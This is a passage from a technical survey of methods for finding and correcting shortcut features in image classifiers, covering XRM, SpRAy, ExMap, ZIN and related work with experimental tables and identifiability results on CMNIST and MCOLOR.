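XRM treats the feature that the twins learn first as the shortcut. To see when this fails, Pezeshki and colleagues compared ERM and XRM on four versions of CMNIST. Shape is the reliable feature in two of them and colour in the other two. The unreliable feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. The table gives average test accuracy, and the last column shows the accuracy a classifier would get using only the reliable feature.

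| Reliable feature | Shape agrees in training | Colour agrees in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Reliable feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM helps in both versions where shape is the reliable feature and does serious damage in both versions where colour is. Its effect depends on which feature is easier to learn, not on which one predicts the label better. Encouragingly, XRM scored 82% in the second row even though shape had a ten-point advantage over colour, probably because the twins learned colour first and the flips then reinforced it. EIIL failed on CMNIST when shape became a much better predictor than colour, because its reference model learned shape. The two tests used different agreement rates, so their results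 are not directly comparable.

The first and last rows have the same agreement rates in training, as do the middle two. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that a user with only the pooled training data could not tell whether to apply XRM or ERM. They recommend XRM for problems where the fastest feature to learn is likely to be a shortcut, which the user has to judge from the task.

### Wrong labels

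A confident mistake on a held-out example can also mean that the example's label is wrong. CrossSplit, a 2023 method for training on noisy labels, uses this interpretation. Like XRM, it trains two networks on separate halves of the data, and it corrects labels to stop the networks from memorizing wrong ones. Pezeshki and colleagues note the resemblance but do not test XRM with added label noise.

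Holding data out prevents memorization, but it does not separate wrong labels from minority examples. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", a twin that relies on the background will predict "landbird", whether or not it was trained on the image. Wrong labels would therefore dilute XRM's minority environment, as they dilute an ordinary error set. They would also raise the number of flips, which XRM uses to choose its settings.

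XRM's success on CMNIST is little evidence of how it handles wrong labels, even though 25% of the labels there are deliberately wrong. CMNIST assigns colours based on the labels after the random flips, so a mislabelled digit usually has the colour that matches its wrong label. If the twins use colour, their predictions are no more likely to differ from the given label on a mislabelled digit than on any other, and the wrong labels spread evenly over both environments. If some Waterbirds labels were wrong, the background would usually match the true bird instead of the label, and the wrong labels would collect in the minority environment.

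Group DRO is itself sensitive to label noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% when 10% of the training labels were flipped, and to 52.2% at 30%. On CelebA, it fell from 89.3% to 66.9% and 54.8% at the same noise levels. These runs used human group labels, so even a perfect split from XRM would not have prevented the drop.

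## SpRAy: clustering explanation maps when minority examples are scarce

A network can misclassify a held-out image because it relied on a shortcut or because the label is wrong, and the mistake alone does not show which part of the image mattered. An attribution map shows this roughly by scoring how much each pixel contributed to one prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters these maps to find the different strategies a model uses across a whole dataset.

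### How SpRAy works

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the layers to the pixels. If neuron *i* contributes *z<sub>ij</sub>* to neuron *j*, and *j* has relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*, then *i* receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. Each neuron passes back all of its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

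SpRAy then takes four steps:

1. Compute a map for each image of interest, such as all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Show the well-separated clusters to a person, who decides what each one means.

Spectral clustering starts from a matrix *S* of similarities between maps. The version that Delzer and Bender describe then computes the eigenvalues of *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of *S*. If the maps fell into four groups, with no similarity between maps in different groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data, these four are only close to zero, and a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four clusters.

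### The horses and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that summarizes small patches of an image. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, almost the same as the 81.6% of a deep network, so the test scores did not show that the two models worked differently.

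The maps for the horse images formed four clusters. The relevant pixels were on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a copyright tag in the last two, one for portrait images and one for landscape images. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

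The deep network did not rely on the tag, but it had learned a different shortcut. The researchers had padded images to make them square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually added plain blue sky. SpRAy isolated a cluster of aeroplane images for which the network's prediction relied on this padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

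Unlike an error set, these clusters include images that the model classifies correctly. Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy "semi-automated" because a person still has to judge which strategies are valid. That person reviews a handful of clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps, and every image takes the label of its cluster. Combining the cluster labels with the class labels gives the discovered groups.

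The judgement can still require expertise. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that a dermatologist's skin marking has a medical meaning even though it does not cause the diagnosis. They also distinguish objects with a clear location, such as rulers and plasters, from colour or brightness shifts. A heatmap can outline the objects but not the shifts, which affect the whole image.

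Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling work further. They use a few confirmed examples to estimate the direction in the network's feature space that corresponds to the shortcut, then rank all other images by how strongly their features point in that direction. An annotator checks the highest-ranked images, and the corrected labels improve the estimate for the next round.

### ExMap: using the clusters without inspection

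ExMap (Chakraborty et al., 2024) leaves out the human inspection. It computes LRP maps for the validation images, clusters them across all classes, and combines the clusters with the class labels to form groups. It then uses these groups to retrain the network's last layer by deep feature reweighting.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that clustering explanation maps should work better than clustering features, as GEORGE does, because a map leaves out whatever did not affect the prediction. The table compares the two approaches using the same retraining method. The coloured MNIST dataset has two classes and a 99% correlation between colour and class. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify cars as city or country types, and the background and a second object both act as shortcuts. The scores are worst-group accuracies for one shortcut at a time.

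| Dataset | ERM | Feature clusters | ExMap | True validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, second object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Maps had only a small advantage here, as on Waterbirds and CelebA. They helped much more when both UrbanCars shortcuts were present. On images where both were misleading, accuracy was 69.0 points below average with ERM, 63.4 with feature clusters, 30.7 with ExMap, and 14.2 with true labels for both shortcuts.

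ExMap scored best on Waterbirds in the comparison in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, but it clusters and retrains on validation images that include 599 birds on mismatched backgrounds. The CelebA validation images it uses include 182 blond men.

### A test with ten minority images

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study tested SpRAy with far fewer minority examples. They used five datasets:

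| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour differences between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

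For each dataset except Follicles, they built two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, both classes have 490 images that fit the shortcut and 10 that do not. In the asymmetric version, only one class is split 490 to 10, and the other has 250 images with each value of the shortcut attribute. The 10 images in a minority group are divided into eight for training and two for validation. Follicles keeps its natural distribution of 1,507 images, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

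The starting point was a small ERM network for each version. On seven of the nine versions, the network classified every training image correctly, so an error set from the finished network would have been empty. Delzer and Bender then applied five correction methods to the same networks:

- Deep feature reweighting uses a balanced set of eight images per group (93 for Follicles).
- Group DRO continues training the whole network.
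- P-ClArC estimates the shortcut's direction *v* in the network's features and adds a layer that replaces the features *a* with *a* − *vv*<sup>⊤</sup>(*a* − *z*), where *z* is the average for images without the shortcut. All images then have the same value along *v*. The rest of the network can be retrained afterwards.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along *v*.
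- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to edit each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The first four methods need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran each once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

### How accurate the SpRAy labels were

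Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

The table shows what SpRAy's minority groups contained, with counts worked out from the group sizes and accuracies in the study.

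| Dataset | Minority group | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Correctly assigned | True size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, strong watermark | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 | 10 |
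| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Follicles | Primordial, large | 92 | 70 | 125 |
| Follicles | Growing, small | 145 | 92 | 114 |

SpRAy gave no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling, either version of Blond, or the healthy images in symmetric Camelyon17. Overall label accuracy was 99.7% and 99.3% on the two versions of Squares, 96% on symmetric Smiling, 88% on Follicles and 83% on asymmetric Camelyon17. These averages hide the errors that matter most. On Smiling, 96% of all labels were right, but 24 of the 30 images in one minority group did not belong there. (The Follicles group sizes in this comparison also differ from those the study gives elsewhere.)

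### Why the clustering breaks

SpRAy needs maps that look alike within a group and different between groups. A tag in the corner of a photograph produces such maps. But gender in CelebA involves beards, hairstyles, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the maps of ten blond men may have little in common.

Several of the shortcuts are also continuous. Every Smiling image has a watermark with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1, and Delzer and Bender split the groups at 0.5. An image at 0.49 looks almost the same as one at 0.51, so there may be no gap for a clustering algorithm to find. Follicle size has the same problem.

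Extreme imbalance makes the minority even harder to find by clustering. Ten images are 2% of their class. The calculation used earlier for GEORGE implies that, with two clusters, separating such a small minority gives a lower k-means error than cutting the majority in half only if the minority lies more than 5.7 standard deviations from the rest.

In small samples, other features can also correlate with the label by chance. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, all in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the hospital's colours. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The network may have used these features, but there were no labels to test this.

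SpRAy can also perform poorly when the groups are balanced. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but SpRAy identified the hospital correctly for only about two thirds of them. The best layer for computing the maps varied by dataset. A middle layer worked better than the penultimate one on Squares, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers.

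### What happened when SpRAy labels replaced true labels

The study's main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. Arrows show the change from true labels to SpRAy labels. Rows without arrows are the versions where SpRAy failed.

| Dataset | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6 → 86.8% | 78.6 → 76.1% | 61.3 → 64.2% | 52.1 → 52.1% |
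| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4 → 90.4% | 85.2 → 76.2% | 77.1 → 76.8% | 73.9 → 68.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7 → 57.0% | 65.9 → 64.6% | 56.3 → 59.6% | 57.5 → 54.0% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
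| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1 → 75.8% | 81.5 → 76.5% | 81.0 → 77.0% | 81.8 → 77.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8 → 68.8% | 76.6 → 78.3% | 79.2 → 73.5% | 82.7 → 76.1% |
| Average change, in points | – | – | −3.4 | −3.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

Average worst-group accuracy fell further, by 5.4 points for deep feature reweighting, 2.5 for group DRO, 10.9 for P-ClArC and 9.3 for RR-ClArC. Group DRO's small average drop includes large changes in both directions. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6% on asymmetric Camelyon17 and rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on symmetric Smiling.

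These averages cover only the five versions on which SpRAy worked, so they understate how much performance drops without labels. Label quality cannot explain all the changes. On asymmetric Squares, seven of the 1,000 SpRAy labels were wrong, but P-ClArC lost nine points. On symmetric Squares, three labels were wrong, and RR-ClArC gained seven points. Differences of this size can evidently arise by chance.

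CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. It needed no group labels, but it needed a teacher to judge edited images. Delzer and Bender used a model trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human expert. A person would have had to judge about 4,000 images for each 1,000-image dataset, because there were four edited images for each original.

Deep feature reweighting normally uses held-out data, but here it reused training images. This put it at a disadvantage because the network had usually already learned to classify those images perfectly, leaving little to correct.

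### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

If a minority group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of them therefore lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points, even if every group label is correct.

Trying many settings increases the risk of choosing a model that did well by chance. Suppose a model classifies 40% of each minority group correctly. In a symmetric dataset, its chance of getting all four minority validation images right is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or 2.6%. P-ClArC's search covered at least 52 combinations of settings. If 52 such models made independent errors, there would be a 74% chance that at least one got all four right.

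This problem occurred in the study's experiments with true group labels. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC's validation score was highest when the new layer came after the network's first layer, but its test score was highest when the new layer came after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test set, while another way of estimating the shortcut's direction would have given 81.1%.

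Wrong group labels made model selection even harder. On symmetric Smiling, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best candidates by validation score did about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels. The SpRAy labels were good enough to train this candidate, but errors in the validation labels meant that a worse model was chosen. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had fewer settings to tune.

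High scores on the standard benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on datasets with only a few minority examples. ExMap reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4% on CelebA, with the same task and shortcut for which SpRAy gave no usable labels in Delzer and Bender's study. But each blond man in the CelebA validation set accounts for only about half a point of his group's accuracy, compared with 50 points in Delzer and Bender's validation set.

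The two studies differ in more than the number of minority images. ExMap started from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, while Delzer and Bender trained theirs from scratch on 800 images. Chakraborty and colleagues also judged ExMap mainly by its final accuracy, which can be good even when the clusters are rough. Their coloured MNIST validation set had only 45 and 49 images in its minority groups, each under 0.5% of the data, and ExMap's accuracy still came within two points of that reached with true labels. A few dozen minority examples may therefore be enough when the shortcut is simple, even if they are a tiny share of the data.

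## CMNIST and MCOLOR: when the data cannot say which feature is spurious

More minority examples make a split easier to find, but they don't show which of two features is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that it is impossible to tell from inputs and labels alone, however many examples there are. They compared CMNIST, the coloured digits on which EIIL did well, with a dataset they called MCOLOR. The two have the same training distribution, but colour is the shortcut in CMNIST and the feature to keep in MCOLOR.

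### Two processes behind one dataset

Each image has a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values. The training data mix two environments of equal size.

In CMNIST, shape determines the label, but 25% of labels are flipped at random. Colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of images, depending on the environment. In MCOLOR, colour determines the label, but 15% of labels are flipped at random. Shape matches the label in 80% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second.

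Within an environment, whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does, so the probabilities multiply:

| Matches the label | CMNIST, first environment | CMNIST, second environment | CMNIST, mixed | MCOLOR, first environment | MCOLOR, second environment | MCOLOR, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680 | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.6375 |
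| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.150 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.120 | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.200 | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.170 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050 | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The two mixed columns are identical. Only colour's agreement with the label changes across environments in CMNIST, and only shape's changes in MCOLOR, so someone who knows the environments can still tell the processes apart. Mixing the environments hides this difference. Colour is also easier to recognize than shape in both datasets, so ease of recognition doesn't reveal which feature is spurious either.

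### One method, two test sets

In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of images. The first two rows below give the scores of hypothetical rules that each use a single feature, and the rest give Lin and colleagues' results.

| Method | Knows the environments | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-only rule | – | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
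| Colour-only rule | – | 85% | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

EIIL, ERM and Learning from Failure, which were not given the environments, each had almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as one would expect from identical data. On both, EIIL relied on shape, while ERM and Learning from Failure relied mostly on colour. Only IRM, which was given the environments, switched features between the datasets. The training data do not determine which feature is spurious, which also explains why XRM helped on one version of CMNIST and did harm on another with the same agreement rates.

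Tuning on validation data from the same mixture cannot help, because that mixture is also the same for both datasets. A short calculation shows that no classifier based on shape and colour can score above about 55% on both test sets, where guessing scores 50%.

### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 1 of *ZIN* extends the example to other data. If a process with invariant features *X<sub>v</sub>* (in *ZIN*, the direct causes of the label) and spurious features *X<sub>s</sub>* generates a mixed distribution of inputs and labels, then a second process with different invariant features generates the same distribution. At least one of the second process's invariant features was spurious in the first.

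With one feature of each kind, the proof swaps their roles. Draw the old spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, then the old cause given both. The chain rule of probability guarantees the same result:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

Each step is a legitimate mechanism with its own random noise. For CMNIST, a coin toss sets the colour, and the label disagrees with the colour if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.15. The proof reconstructs only the mixed data and does not specify how the second process varies between environments. In MCOLOR, shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages to the 75% in the mixed data.

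Waterbirds can also be read in a second way. Its training images would look the same if the task were to name the background, 5% of the labels were wrong, and the birds always matched the labels. The 240 images usually counted as minority examples would then be label errors. This is why error sets and learned splits so easily mix minority examples with label errors.

The theorem applies to the exact distribution, so collecting more of the same data does not help. It rules out a procedure that sees only inputs and labels and is right for every process, but a procedure can still be right whenever its assumption holds, as EIIL was on CMNIST. The theorem also does not imply that the two processes are equally common in practice.

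Even known environments do not always reveal which feature is spurious. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) separates two requirements. The environments must vary enough to expose a missing cause, or a model that uses only some of the causes also passes the invariance test. They must also vary enough to expose an effect of the label, or a model that uses that effect can pass. Finding the invariant feature may also be computationally hard. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs data on which an exhaustive search finds this feature from a manageable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a related problem that the paper assumes to be hard.

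### The assumption behind each method

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) concludes that "an assumption of bias is required" when the shortcut is unknown. Between them, the methods in earlier sections make three different assumptions.

| Methods | Assumption about the shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, neural classification trees, EIIL, XRM | The reference model learns it first or relies on it most | The intended feature is the easier or stronger one, as in MCOLOR |
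| GEORGE, SpRAy, ExMap | Examples with different values of it form separate clusters in the features or explanation maps | The clusters follow something else, or the attribute has no clear gap between its values |
| Learning to Split | Dividing the data along it causes the largest generalization gap | Another division causes an equal or larger gap |

On CMNIST, the third assumption may do little to determine which feature is treated as spurious. If the testing split holds the 25% of images whose shape does not match the label, shape is right on every training image and wrong on every testing image. The same is true of colour if the testing split holds the 15% of images whose colour does not match. In both cases, a Predictor that follows the feature that is always right in training scores 0% on the testing split. Because the default training share is 75%, the size penalty is zero for the shape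 split and 0.03 for the colour split. The objective therefore slightly favours treating shape as the shortcut. However, the search would probably reach the colour split first, since early Predictors tend to learn colour.

Even after measuring how well each feature predicts the label, we still have to assume which feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared how well core and spurious features separate the labels in datasets that combine several kinds of input. The difference was small, and in some tests on film genres and emotional speech the spurious features did as well or better.

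### Environments from time or place

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use an auxiliary variable *Z*, such as the time or location of each example. Such information often comes with the data, although no one has divided it into environments. Their method, ZIN, trains a function ρ that takes only *Z* and gives each example a probability of belonging to each of *K* environments. If Φ is the model's representation, ω its shared classifier, and ω<sub>*k*</sub> a classifier for environment *k* alone, ZIN solves

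$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

*R* is the average loss on all the data, and *R*<sub>ρ<sup>(*k*)</sup></sub> is the part that comes from environment *k*. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier for that environment would reduce its loss. If the representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, the reduction is zero. The function ρ is trained to divide the data so that the total reduction is as large as possible, while the model learns a representation that keeps it small.

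The penalty can be a weak signal. With the true CMNIST environments, a model that uses both shape and colour has a penalty of about 0.0085, and its ordinary loss is about 0.21 lower than a shape-only model's. The shape-only model therefore has the lower total loss only if the penalty weight λ is above about 24.

*Z* has to meet two conditions:

1. Once the invariant features are known, *Z* adds no information about the label.
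2. For every spurious feature, some division based on *Z* changes that feature's relation to the label.

If the first condition fails, the penalty can make the model drop a true cause, and if the second fails, the model can keep a shortcut. Lin and colleagues prove that, under further technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to select the right features. They extend the positive result to linear mixtures of features, but have no guarantee for general neural networks.

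The first condition also explains why ρ must not take the label as input. Otherwise, it could put all examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in another. The environment would then reveal the label, and even a true cause would look unstable. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL can do this because it assigns each example to an environment separately.

They tested the conditions on simulated data in which a shortcut's strength varied from north to south but not from east to west. With the north–south coordinate as *Z*, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2%. With the east–west coordinate, it was 16.8%, hardly better than ERM's 16.6%. When ρ received the input and label instead, accuracy was 58.9%, almost the same as EIIL's 58.7%.

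The next table compares ZIN with other methods on a simulation with a shift over time and on three real datasets. For CelebA, the task is to recognize smiling, with gender as the shortcut. The land-cover models were trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on African locations, and the house-price models were trained on houses built in 1950 or earlier and tested on newer ones. The scores are accuracies in the worst test environment, except that land cover has a single test set and house prices are scored by squared error, where lower is better.

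| Method | Simulation | CelebA, smiling | Land cover | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.3% | 47.6% | 58.3% | 0.67 |
| EIIL | 16.8% | 50.5% | 64.8% | 1.39 |
| ZIN | 85.4% | 67.3% | 66.1% | 0.48 |
| IRM, environments supplied | 85.5% | 75.0% | – | 0.68 |

For house prices, *Z* was the year of construction. ZIN divided the data itself and did better than IRM, which used five ten-year periods chosen by hand. On land cover, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as *Z* but 62.5% with climate, which violates the first condition because it helps predict land cover.

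The CelebA result needed seven other facial annotations, including age, glasses and high cheekbones. With only one of them, ZIN scored 47.6%, the same as ERM. High cheekbones are a questionable choice because smiling raises the cheeks, and Lin and colleagues themselves exclude variables that the label affects.

ZIN therefore needs a judgement about cause and effect instead of environment labels. The user has to know enough about the task to believe that the first condition holds, but doesn't have to name the shortcut.

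### Later attempts to do without that knowledge

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) object that the first condition is hard to check without knowing the invariant features. Their method, TIVA, searches the input for something that is independent of the label but affects how the shortcut relates to the label. For example, suppose photographers use a flash equally often for waterbirds and landbirds, but the background matches the bird more often in photographs with flash. TIVA can then use the presence of flash to define the environments.

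The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that no two influences in the data cancel out exactly. Anything the label affects must then be correlated with it, so the flash, which is uncorrelated with the label, is not an effect of it. A variable that is not an effect of the label adds no information about the label once the label's direct causes are known, which gives ZIN's first condition.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. A process in which the background caused the label could produce the same photographs, but only if the flash's effects on the label cancelled out, which the faithfulness assumption rules out. TIVA still cannot identify the spurious feature in CMNIST or MCOLOR, because nothing in their images records the environment.

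TIVA did better than ZIN on land cover, with a score of 68.3%, and on house prices, with an error of 0.43. On CelebA, two versions of TIVA scored 60.3% and 45.7% in the worst test environment, both below ZIN's 67.3%.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules. They then propose two minimal assumptions: the shortcut's link to the label must vary between environments, and the invariant and spurious features must not be equally predictive in any environment. The second assumption does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although they write that it does. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both environments of CMNIST and of MCOLOR. Both datasets satisfy both assumptions, and they still have the same distribution when their environments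 are mixed.

The GALA method compares examples that a reference model gets right with those it gets wrong. The theorem supporting it also assumes that, within a class, the spurious parts of these two sets have nothing in common. This comes close to assuming that the reference model has already separated the shortcut.

GALA works well when that happens. On graphs where the spurious part was more predictive than the invariant part (90% against 70%), it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. When the invariant part was more predictive (80% against 60%), it scored 84.3% and ERM scored 77.3%. But none of these synthetic datasets swaps the roles of the two parts while leaving the training data unchanged, as MCOLOR does. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert infers environments from an ERM model's representation and has promising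 early results on CMNIST. Testing its method on MCOLOR would also be informative.

A second dataset can also supply the missing information. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) uses comparison data whose group proportions differ from those in the training data. If colour matched the label in 85% of the training images but only 50% of the comparison images, while shape matched it in 75% of both, the user would have reason to suspect colour. The comparison data act as another environment, and someone has to know that they differ from the training data in the right way.

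### How far to trust simplicity

Without such information, it is often reasonable to assume that networks learn the shortcut first. Backgrounds, watermarks and negation words are easier to recognize than the features people care about. Few people need a deep network for a task as simple as naming a digit's colour, so problems like MCOLOR may be rare. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) also provides direct evidence for the assumption on coloured digits, where colour almost completely determined a network's output during the first two epochs.

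But a network does not always learn one feature and then the other. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built data from two mathematical functions, one for the core feature and a simpler one for the shortcut. When they used staircase functions, which networks learn one term at a time, the networks learned parts of both features at once. There may then be no stage in training when the errors isolate the minority examples, and they show that methods relying on such a stage can fail completely. They also found that even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature could slow learning of the core feature.

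The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed cost *L* for the model and an extra cost *D* for each example that the model predicts imperfectly. A network should prefer the robust feature to a simpler shortcut once the number of examples *N* satisfies

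$$N > \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{robust}}}$$

If the robust model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the network switches to it at 10,000 examples. In CMNIST, colour is both simpler and more predictive than shape, so no amount of data would make a network rely on shape alone. In MCOLOR, relying on colour gives the right answer.

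A network's preference for simple features can also protect it when the misleading feature is more complex, such as a large set of watermark patterns that reveal where each image came from. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that the network will keep using the simpler, robust feature until it has enough data to make the watermarks worth learning. Until then, a method that treats the first feature learned as the shortcut would remove the robust feature.

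Which feature a network learns first also depends on its design and training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph, both of which predicted the label. A network with standard ReLU activations relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function could make the network rely more on either the digit or the photograph. The choice of optimizer also had an effect in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which added a spurious pixel to digit images. Ordinary gradient descent did better than the Muon optimizer when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright, because gradient descent concentrated on the dominant feature while Muon learned both together.

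## UNMASK and GH-ESD: naming the shortcut and testing it

Judging whether a feature is spurious requires knowing what the feature is. A cluster, an error set or a learned split is only a list of examples, so someone still has to work out what the examples share and whether the model depends on it. Slice discovery, the search for coherent subsets of data where a model does poorly, addresses both problems. Early methods split the data and then described the parts, whereas UNMASK and GH-ESD start from descriptions and test them.

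### Domino and FACTS

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies near phrases that describe it. Domino, which supplied AGRO's starting clusters, fits a mixture model to the images' CLIP embeddings, their labels and the classifier's predictions. Each cluster, or slice, therefore tends to contain images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. To name a slice, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from several thousand candidates. For a slice of waterbirds on land, subtracting the average waterbird embedding should leave something close to "land".

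To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems, each with a model that did badly on a planted slice because the slice was rare in training, was often mislabeled, or broke a correlation the model had learned. Only the last of these causes involves a shortcut. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the first phrase it chose was the correct name or a synonym for 41% of the correlation slices.

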